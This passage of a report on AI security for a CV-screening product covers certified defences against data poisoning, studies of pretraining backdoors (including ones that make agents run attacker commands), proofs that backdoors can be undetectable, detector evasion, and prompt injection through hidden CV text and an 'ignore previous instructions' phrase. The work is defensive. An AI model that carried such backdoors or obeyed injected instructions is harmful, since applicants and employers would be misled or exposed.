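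The gains were modest. With 10 poisoned records, the share of photographs with a certified correct answer rose from 46.44 to 50.31 per cent, and the largest gain across the three sets of pictures was 4.77 percentage points. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, but the photograph result required 1,600 models instead of the original 50. At the 1.5 minutes per model that Levine and Feizi reported, training them on one graphics card would take about 40 hours, compared with 75 minutes for 50 models. That is practical for a small classifier that the manufacturer retrains twice a year.

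Certified gradient training needs only one model. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), Sosnin, Müller and colleagues calculate a range for each weight that covers every value it could have reached under an attack within set limits, and update the ranges at each training step. If the model gives the same answer for all weights within the final ranges, no such attack could have changed that answer. Ordinary training works unmodified if the attacker can only make small changes to existing records, but training must cap the influence of each record if the attacker can insert anything.

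The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. However, the ranges assume the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack achieves, and they often become too wide to be useful unless training is short and uses large batches of records. In a comparison on handwritten digits with false labels, the method never outperformed Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 3,000 models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the approach to machine unlearning and to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model.

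Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this slack by treating training and testing as one optimisation problem whose solution is the worst possible attack, so the limit is exact. So far this works only for linear models with 80 to 320 training records. On a set of 100 records, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only for up to five false labels, so the method is far from handling 100,000 CVs.

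Mohgaonkar and colleagues improved the voting method by calculating how many false labels each model can withstand. If it took three false labels to change each "reject" vote, an attacker would need 165 to change 55 votes. On the photographs, the method withstood a median of 219 false labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. A manufacturer might therefore get a strong guarantee from a few models, each trained on plenty of data. But the result covers only false labels, and it is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate if they are very wide.

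Ghitu and Wicker extended the voting method to language models, which would matter if the manufacturer fine-tuned its language model on its own examples. They divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing the right software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent, to change which tool the models chose by vote. The vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card because the 500 models ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model without fine-tuning. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not any poison in the model the manufacturer started from.

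### Poisoned documents fetched at run time

Searching old CVs and passing the results to the language model is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Dividing the training data would not stop an applicant's false statement about the forklift licence from reaching the model through this search, because the search involves no training.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which applies voting to retrieved documents. The program splits the documents into separate groups, has the language model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A poisoned document can affect only the answer from its own group. Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so the program can't just count identical replies. Ghitu and Wicker describe two solutions. In one, the program collects keywords that occur in many of the answers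 and has the model write a final answer from them. In the other, it combines the model's next-token probabilities from each document and accepts a token only if it leads by a clear margin.

Suppose the program fetches ten documents about the vacancy, of which nine mention the licence requirement and one denies it. The keyword method would keep the requirement. But the guarantee depends on how many of the fetched documents are poisoned. With only ten fetched, an attacker who writes six CVs that closely match the search terms may win the vote, even if the store contains a million honest documents. Voting also works badly when only one document contains the right answer, or when the model has to compare two documents to find it.

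Researchers have since proposed other defences. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) cites ReliabilityRAG, a defence for web search that also comes with a proof. *GuardRAG* (2026) filters the retrieved documents before the model uses them. Its evaluation used established attacks on public sets of questions, so the results are evidence that it works against those attacks but don't guarantee protection against new ones.

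In the forklift example, the manufacturer can more simply use ordinary code to make the program take job requirements only from documents that the employer has signed, never from CVs. An applicant could then still lie about their own qualifications but not about what the job requires, and planted instructions would still need other measures.

### Tests with planted poison

A manufacturer that can't afford 250 models, or wants to check its filters, can poison its own data on purpose and see what happens. A test of the CV classifier might go like this:

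1. Write 100 fake applications that mention a non-existent diploma. An outside attacker can't choose the recruiter's decision, so the CVs must be good enough for recruiters to mark them "invite".
2. Add them to a copy of the training data by the normal route, so that the signature checks and filters have a chance to stop them.
3. Retrain the classifier exactly as for a release.
4. Take 1,000 other CVs that the classifier normally rejects, add the diploma to each, and count how many the new classifier invites.
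5. Give the same 1,000 CVs to a classifier trained without the fake applications, because any extra diploma might improve a CV's chances.
6. Repeat the test with different triggers, numbers of fake applications and random seeds.

The difference between the two classifiers is the effect of the poison. By varying the number of fake applications, the manufacturer can estimate how many an attacker would need. It can also set the limit for an acceptable result in advance, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires.

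Ghitu and Wicker ran a test of this kind on language models. They used an existing attack to manipulate 10 per cent of the data used to teach a model which replies people prefer. They then compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models trained on separate parts. In the case where the attack worked best, its success rate was 48.9 per cent against the single model and 5.73 per cent against the vote. With 20 parts, the proof can cover at most ten changed records, so the vote gave much more protection in the test than could have been proved. But the attack was not designed to defeat voting, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

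The number of retrainings also limits what such a test can show. If the backdoor fails in each of 20 independent retrainings, the manufacturer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it works in less than about 14 per cent of retrainings, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 retrainings, all without a working backdoor, and the result would still apply only to the kind of poison the testers planted. Testers unaware of subliminal learning, for example, would not have planted the poison that Draganov and colleagues used.

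The test also cannot reveal poison that someone else has already put into the 100,000 applications. The comparison classifier was trained on the same applications, so it may have the same backdoor, and the testers don't know the trigger.

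## What can be shown about a model bought or downloaded from someone else?

The manufacturer of the CV-screening program can prove that its copy of the downloaded language model is the file the publisher released. It can also search that file for the kinds of backdoor that researchers know how to find, but it cannot prove that the model is free of backdoors. The certificates available for the classifier don't help, because they require control of the training data, and the manufacturer has never seen the language model's training texts.

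An outsider could have planted documents on web pages that the publisher later collected for training. The publisher, or one of its employees, could have built in a backdoor during training. An intruder could have replaced the finished file on the download site.

### How little poison a large model needs

A language model first learns from a huge quantity of general text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

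The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, were trained on about 10 or 40. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest models received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text at random positions. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless backdoor, which was to write gibberish after the trigger.

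The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

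Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also did not pretrain models with more than 13 billion weights or test complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

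A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training and whether it can cause harmful actions. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text of three models, then trained each on clean data to become an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. When the trigger was a phrase that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string inside a document, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The second case is closer to the CV-screening program, because an applicant would have to put the trigger in a CV. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command, and they scored about as well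 as clean models on tests of general ability.

The poison in that experiment came to 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in 250 documents. But the largest model sometimes ran the command even when the poison's share was 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens.

It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better as models grew. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for poison that makes a model favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The two attacks differ too much for either result to refute the other, so a manufacturer shouldn't cite its model's size as a protection.

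### Why inspection cannot rule out every backdoor

A dishonest publisher can do more than poison data, because it controls the whole training process. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing a few digits of the amount they request. The same scheme would work for a classifier that sorts CVs.

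"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let *h* be an honestly trained model, *h̃* a backdoored one, and *D* any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers "clean" or "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

| Pr[ D(h) = clean ] − Pr[ D(h̃) = clean ] | ≤ negl(λ)

where λ measures the strength of the attacker's secret key and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero extremely fast as λ grows. A test that clears 99 per cent of honest models therefore also clears practically 99 per cent of the backdoored ones. The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, so better scanners would not help.

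Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two situations. In the *black-box* case, the inspector can only feed inputs to the model and see its answers. The attacker can then backdoor any model by using a digital signature scheme. The altered model checks whether inconspicuous details of the input form a valid signature, and gives the attacker's answer if they do. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so running millions of test CVs would not help.

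In the *white-box* case, the inspector also sees every weight and all the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: those based on "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and hides the key by tampering only with the random numbers from which training starts. To tell these from ordinary random numbers, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that is assumed to be too hard for any program to solve in a reasonable time. For the Fourier model, this is a lattice problem of the kind some modern encryption relies on.

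Later work covers more kinds of models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box idea to language models and to networks whose workings the attacker has deliberately scrambled. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deep networks. Its honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would not be enough to tell them apart.

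These proofs show that an attacker could build such a backdoor, not that any popular open-weight model contains one. They also assume an attacker who controls more than the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this assumption is essential. If a training program can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn to recognise the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning. So an outsider who only poisons labels cannot hide a trigger as securely as a cryptographic key.

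Kaneko's result is less useful to the CV-screening manufacturer than it seems, because it depends on the defender already having examples of the trigger, and the manufacturer has none. But it does show why the choice of publisher matters so much. A scan has some chance of finding poison planted by an outsider, but a capable and dishonest publisher might leave nothing that a scan could find. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the risk of a backdoor in a classifier from an untrusted party "must be assumed".

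### What detectors find in practice

Most real attackers will probably use simpler methods, and against those, detectors have improved. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of the hidden behaviour. It exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

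1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's request, and let it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the fragments that keep recurring in this output.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and different from the usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
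4. Try out the ten most suspicious fragments and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give one fixed reply, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The team trained nearly all the backdoored models itself, and the 41 fixed-reply models all had the same hidden reply. Microsoft (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence and says that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

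A backdoor triggered by a subject instead of a phrase is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. In a test of the scanner's premise, the model wrote 512 texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assume the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. The most successful method, also the simplest, added each of about 24,000 candidate words to some 150 prompts and ranked the words by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the team had put the trigger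 on the candidate list, which a real defender could not do. For a two-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion candidates.

High scores can also be misleading. In one model, 97 per cent of the random words produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Three methods that automatically constructed suspicious inputs produced general-purpose attacks but never found the planted trigger. Such attacks are still worth knowing about, because a model that almost any odd phrase can mislead is a poor choice for reading strangers' CVs.

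A defender can do better with a clean model to compare against. Many models on download sites are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model, and the difference between the two sets of weights contains whatever the fine-tuning added. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from this difference for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect model. The method needs the base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, and was tested only on small models. When Khilar trained a backdoored model to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it could, recovery fell to zero and the backdoor worked as well as before.

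*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several such methods on a model with 4 billion weights. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words listed by the best method included one that described the hidden behaviour. No single method withstood both of the evasion techniques tested. No refinement of these methods can reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the backdoor is in both sets of weights and subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

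Larger models are also harder to check. Khilar reports that one type of detector separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, similarly concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" (quoted in Khilar).

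A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, while the model is in use. In 2024 Anthropic trained probes on simple pairs of sentences, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous. On Anthropic's own backdoored models, the probes scored above 99 per cent, which means they almost always rated a case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a normal one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of prompts with and without a trigger in models that switch language. But a probe can react only when the trigger is present. It could raise an alarm when a doctored CV arrives in 2029, but the manufacturer could not use it in 2027 to show that the model is clean. Both sets of results also come from models whose backdoors the researchers knew.

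### Evidence about where the model came from

Since a manufacturer can learn so little from the finished model, it also needs evidence about the model's history. The simplest evidence is a signature. The publisher signs the weights, as the employers sign their records for the classifier, and the manufacturer checks the signature after downloading and again before each release. As with those records, a valid signature doesn't rule out poisoning, because a publisher can sign a model that is already poisoned.

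The manufacturer also has to check the file for ordinary malware. Microsoft says that an attacker can hide code in a model file that runs when someone loads it, and that normal malware scanners are the first defence. File formats that can hold only numbers prevent most such attacks. Neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are themselves numbers.

The software bill of materials that the CRA requires can include the model, its version and its hash. A fuller list would also name the base model and the training datasets. Like the records of origin in ETSI's standard, this list doesn't prevent attacks, but it helps to trace them later if the publisher disclosed its sources.

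Supplier statements go further by describing how the publisher collected, filtered and tested its data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content, even if they give the weights away. The summary names the main sources, not the individual documents. An honest publisher may also be wrong about its data. If the training documents for a model with 13 billion weights were all about as long as the poisoned ones in the study by Souly and colleagues, there would be about 155 million of them, and the publisher would have to notice 250 poisoned documents among them.

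The most ambitious evidence is a mathematical proof that a given training program, run on given data, produced these weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this as a remedy for their own attack. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, for instance by letting the customer supply them or by having several servers generate them jointly, at least one of which follows the protocol. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also suits only customers who rent computing power and decide everything else themselves, whereas the CV-screening manufacturer downloads a model because the publisher has the expertise. A less demanding variant is for the publisher to save intermediate versions of the weights so that an auditor can repeat a few parts of the training, but the auditor learns nothing about the parts that were not repeated.

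| Evidence | Tampering it excludes | Tampering it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | Replacement of the file after signing, unless somebody stole the key | Poisoned training text, and anything the publisher did |
| List of components and data | None, but it shows who is affected once somebody reports a problem | Whatever the author of the list did not know or left out |
| Supplier statement | None, but it gives the customer a claim to hold the supplier to | False statements, and poison that the supplier overlooked |
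| Proof of training | Weights that did not come from the declared data and program | Poison in the declared data |

Web pages poisoned by an outsider get past all four, because even a perfect proof of training would only confirm that the model was trained on those pages.

### Who answers for a component

Article 13(5) of the CRA requires the manufacturer of the finished product to exercise due diligence when it builds in third-party components, so that they do not compromise the product's security. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, confirms in *Who is responsible for CRA compliance of third-party or Open Source components* (2026) that this includes open-source components. The maker of the CV-screening program therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the model was free or that the publisher's licence excludes all liability.

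The publisher may have no duties under the CRA. Someone who gives software away outside any commercial activity is not a manufacturer under the act, and organisations that support open-source projects have only light duties.

A manufacturer that rents access to a model on another company's servers still has the duty. According to the consultancy Thomas Murray, the Commission's guidance distinguishes cloud processing that is part of the product from external services, which require due diligence under Article 13(5). Renting would leave the CV-screening manufacturer with less evidence, because it could no longer scan the weights or check a hash, and the supplier could change the model at any time. The manufacturer would need a contract to cover what it could not test, for example by requiring the supplier to give notice of every new version.

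The CRA's preamble suggests that a manufacturer can exercise due diligence by checking whether a component has a CE marking, whether it gets regular security updates, and whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it, or by running additional security tests. The first three checks were designed for ordinary software and reveal little about a language model. Vulnerability databases list flaws in code far more often than backdoors in weights, and an open-weight model may never get an update, so the manufacturer has to rely on the tests. If they reveal a backdoor, the manufacturer must report it to whoever maintains the model and deal with it in its own product.

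### The downloaded model in the CV-screening program

The manufacturer should start by choosing a trustworthy publisher, since no later check can make up for a dishonest one. An established publisher that signs its files and describes its data is a better choice than an anonymous account offering a version fine-tuned for recruitment, even if the account's version writes better summaries. If the manufacturer still wants the fine-tuned version, it should compare that version with the base model, or fine-tune the base model itself on records it controls.

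The manufacturer can then run a scanner of Microsoft's type, but such a scanner is best at finding backdoors that produce one fixed reply. The manufacturer has most reason to fear a trigger phrase that produces a glowing summary, with different praise for every CV. The method of Hughes and colleagues fits better, because the manufacturer knows which behaviour would be harmful. It could add each of 24,000 candidate words to each of 150 weak CVs and look for words that turn the summaries favourable. At one second each, the 3.6 million summaries would take about six weeks on one graphics card, or less than two days on 30. The candidates should include the names of qualifications, universities and employers, since an attacker would want a trigger that looks natural in a CV.

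As a rough calculation, suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, that half of these are of the type for which Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41, and that the scanner misses all the others. A clean scan then lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. The manufacturer had set a limit of 1 in 100,000 per attacker for a leaked file. If the attacker is the person who planted the backdoor, the risk after a clean scan is still far above that limit, so the manufacturer has to rely on ordinary code that restricts where the program can send email.

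Code of that kind cannot stop a flattering summary. The manufacturer could have a model from a different publisher summarise the same CV and alert the recruiter when the two summaries disagree. A dishonest publisher would then control only one of the two models. But both publishers may have collected the same web pages, and 250 poisoned documents among those pages could affect both models in the same way.

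## Can a product be built so that prompt injection does no harm?

A manufacturer can build the CV-screening program so that an instruction hidden in a CV cannot make the program send another candidate's file to a stranger, even if the language model follows the instruction. Nobody yet knows how to build a language model that never follows such instructions. A hidden instruction may therefore still produce a flattering summary, and the manufacturer can only test how often that happens.

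### Why SQL injection had a clean fix

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, pasting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks in an SQL command. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, that mark closes the quotation and the database runs the rest as a command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name and sending the name separately, so the database never treats any part of the name as a command.

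In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a remedy like the parameterised queries used against SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model receives both in one sequence of tokens, so there is no difference to enforce. One of the article's examples is a CV containing hidden instructions for a model to approve it for interview.

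David C therefore compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a model where the remaining risk is too high.

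The companies that build the models largely agree. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the model that plans the browser's actions as "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages. Models have improved since then, but in June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

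OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell products that are vulnerable to prompt injection, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. But none of them has proved that a full fix is impossible, and their statements are only about the model, not what a manufacturer can build around it.

### Making the model harder to mislead

Training is the most effective way to make the model itself more resistant. Developers show the model many conversations in which a document contains an instruction, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated version, which rewards an attacking model when its injection works and several defending models when they resist and finish their original tasks. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, which OpenAI then uses to train the models it sells.

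The results are good but uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05 per cent of the attacker's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model trained in this way, but indirect injections succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average. The rate for indirect injections is the relevant one for CVs. The CV-screening program's open-weight model also has only as much of this training as its publisher provided, unless the program's maker adds more.

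Input marking changes how the program presents untrusted text to the model, without changing the model itself. The program can enclose a CV in tags, put a rare symbol between its words, or repeat the recruiter's request after the CV. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that this makes the text's origin clearer to the model but gives no hard guarantee, because the model must still have learned what the marks mean.

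Filters check text before the model reads it, or check the model's output. Some look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword. Others use a second language model to find and delete instructions. CVs are difficult for such a filter because honest ones also contain instructions, such as "please contact my previous employer for a reference". An attacker can also write something that doesn't look like an instruction. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the stories that fraudsters tell people. One was an email about a company restructuring which mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to submit an employee's details. To catch such attacks, a filter would have to detect false claims, often without the facts needed to check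 them.

All these measures make attacks rarer, and a manufacturer should use them. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described a public challenge in June 2026 in which some 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email assistant. He still advised against any product in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, and leaking a CV is irreversible.

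### Limiting what a misled model can do

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the employee, so the company's software caps refunds whether or not the employee spots the lie.

David C relays a rule for setting such limits from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a job applicant may not open other people's CVs or send email from the employer's account, so a model should not be able to do so either while it is reading the applicant's CV.

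*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on a similar principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the CV-screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | "Ask her for the licence" selects a ready-made email |
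| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of steps before it reads any untrusted text | A plan to read and summarise a CV cannot gain an email step |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call turns each document into a simple value, and the program combines the values | Each CV becomes a number of years and a yes or no for each licence |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without reading the documents, and another reads them but cannot act | The planner puts a summary into a report without seeing it |
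| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program | The program handles a request with several steps |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes the answer | A trick typed by a recruiter is gone when the model words its reply |

These designs make a product less general. A program that can only send emails from a fixed list can't write to a candidate about parking at the interview, so the recruiter has to do it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent meant for any task can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

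Google's browser combines limits of this kind with trained defences. A separate model vets each action the planner proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Parker also describes a check, written in ordinary code, on links that a model has generated. The agent can open such a link only if it is a known public address, because an attacker could hide private data in a made-up one. Google can prove properties of that code, but the vetting model is a language model and can misjudge an action, so Google has to test it.

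### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops the dual-LLM pattern into a complete system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts. Suppose a recruiter types "ask this applicant for any missing certificate".

1. A language model called the planner receives the request and a description of the available functions, but not the CV. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the CV, find out which certificate is missing, find the applicant's address, send an email.
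2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. Only the interpreter can open files or send email.
3. When the program needs something from the CV, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, the reader, which cannot call any functions. The reader returns a value in the form that the program asked for, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a label that records where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label. The planner never sees the value.
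5. Before each function call, the interpreter applies a rule that programmers have written in ordinary code. The rule looks at the function, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The labels and rules are necessary because a correct plan can still run on false data. A hidden sentence in the CV could make the reader return the attacker's address as the applicant's. The email would then go to the attacker, even though the plan was what the recruiter wanted. A rule that allows email only to addresses from the application form would block that email.

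### What CaMeL guarantees

The guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Let *u* be everything trusted, meaning the recruiter's request and the descriptions of the functions, and let *d* be all the untrusted text. The planner produces a plan *P(u)* without seeing *d*, and the interpreter then runs the plan on *d*. Whatever an attacker writes, the program's actions belong to the set

{ run( P(u), d ) : d is any text whatsoever }

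and the plan fixes this set before the program opens a single CV. If the plan contains no step that sends email, no CV can make the program send one. This holds however persuasive the hidden text is and however easily the reader gives in to it.

The formula still contains *d*, so a CV can still change the values on which the plan runs. If the plan is to summarise a CV and show the summary to the recruiter, a hidden sentence in the CV can make the summary false, and CaMeL will deliver the false summary correctly labelled as coming from the CV. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that separating the two models stopped only some attacks on data, while strict tracking of labels with precise rules stopped all those in the test. But such rules control where a value may go and cannot detect whether a summary is true.

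A CV can also affect which planned steps the program takes. Suppose the plan is to request the forklift licence if it is missing and otherwise mark the application as complete. A hidden sentence in the CV that makes the reader answer "not missing" gets the application marked as complete. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where an attacker can draw a fake button.

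The guarantee also assumes that the user's request, *u*, is trustworthy. A recruiter can put an injection into *u* by typing it directly or by copying a CV paragraph that contains one into the request box. The rules in step 5 still apply, because the interpreter checks every function call regardless of who asked for it.

A stronger guarantee is noninterference, which requires that changing the untrusted text never changes the protected results. A useful program cannot guarantee this for the summary, because the summary has to depend on what the CV says. But the program can guarantee it for other results, such as the list of people who receive an email.

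### Gaps in the tracking of labels

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels catch every flow of data, and they show two ways secrets can escape. One uses a pair of yes/no values. Suppose the secret is whether a customer's bank balance is high, and both values start as "yes". If the balance is high, the program changes the first value to "no". If the first value is still "yes", the program changes the second to "no". The second value therefore ends up as "yes" exactly when the balance is high. But CaMeL labels a value as secret only when the program changes it. When the balance is high, the program never changes the second value, so it stays unlabelled and the program can send it to anyone.

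The other gap is in the code that restarts CaMeL after a refused action. Each refusal can reveal one yes/no fact about the secret, and nothing tracks the restarts, so an attacker who can cause many of them can reconstruct the secret.

An applicant would find either gap hard to exploit, because the planner writes the program without seeing the CV. Both gaps still matter to an inspector, because they mean a manufacturer that uses CaMeL cannot claim that the labels are proven to work.

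Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes these gaps. Every value carries a label, every operation passes the labels on, and a programmer who wants to treat an untrusted value as trusted has to write that into the code, where a reviewer can find it. They proved noninterference for all programs in the language, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. They checked the proof in Lean, a system in which a computer verifies each step. The proof covers the software that calls the language model, so it holds for any model.

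FIDES, another system that tracks labels, comes with a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed type of agent. It can make an exception for values with few possibilities, on the grounds that these give an attacker little influence. A choice among eight certificates, for example, carries at most three bits of information, far too little to spell out an email address. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such an exception was harmless or a leak. This objection is weaker if the model making the choice has never had access to anything secret.

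### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a widely used set of test tasks for agents, such as paying a bill or rescheduling a meeting, with injections hidden in the material the agent reads. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many of the banking tasks with its rules switched on as with them off. Their own agent kept its checks on throughout and completed about as many as CaMeL did without its rules. Much of the loss may therefore be due to CaMeL's particular rules rather than to label tracking in general.

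Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the fixed plan alone, without any rules, affects task completion. In their 112 industrial maintenance tasks, a coordinating agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo that they adapted for several agents, the drop was also substantial, and again smaller for these two models.

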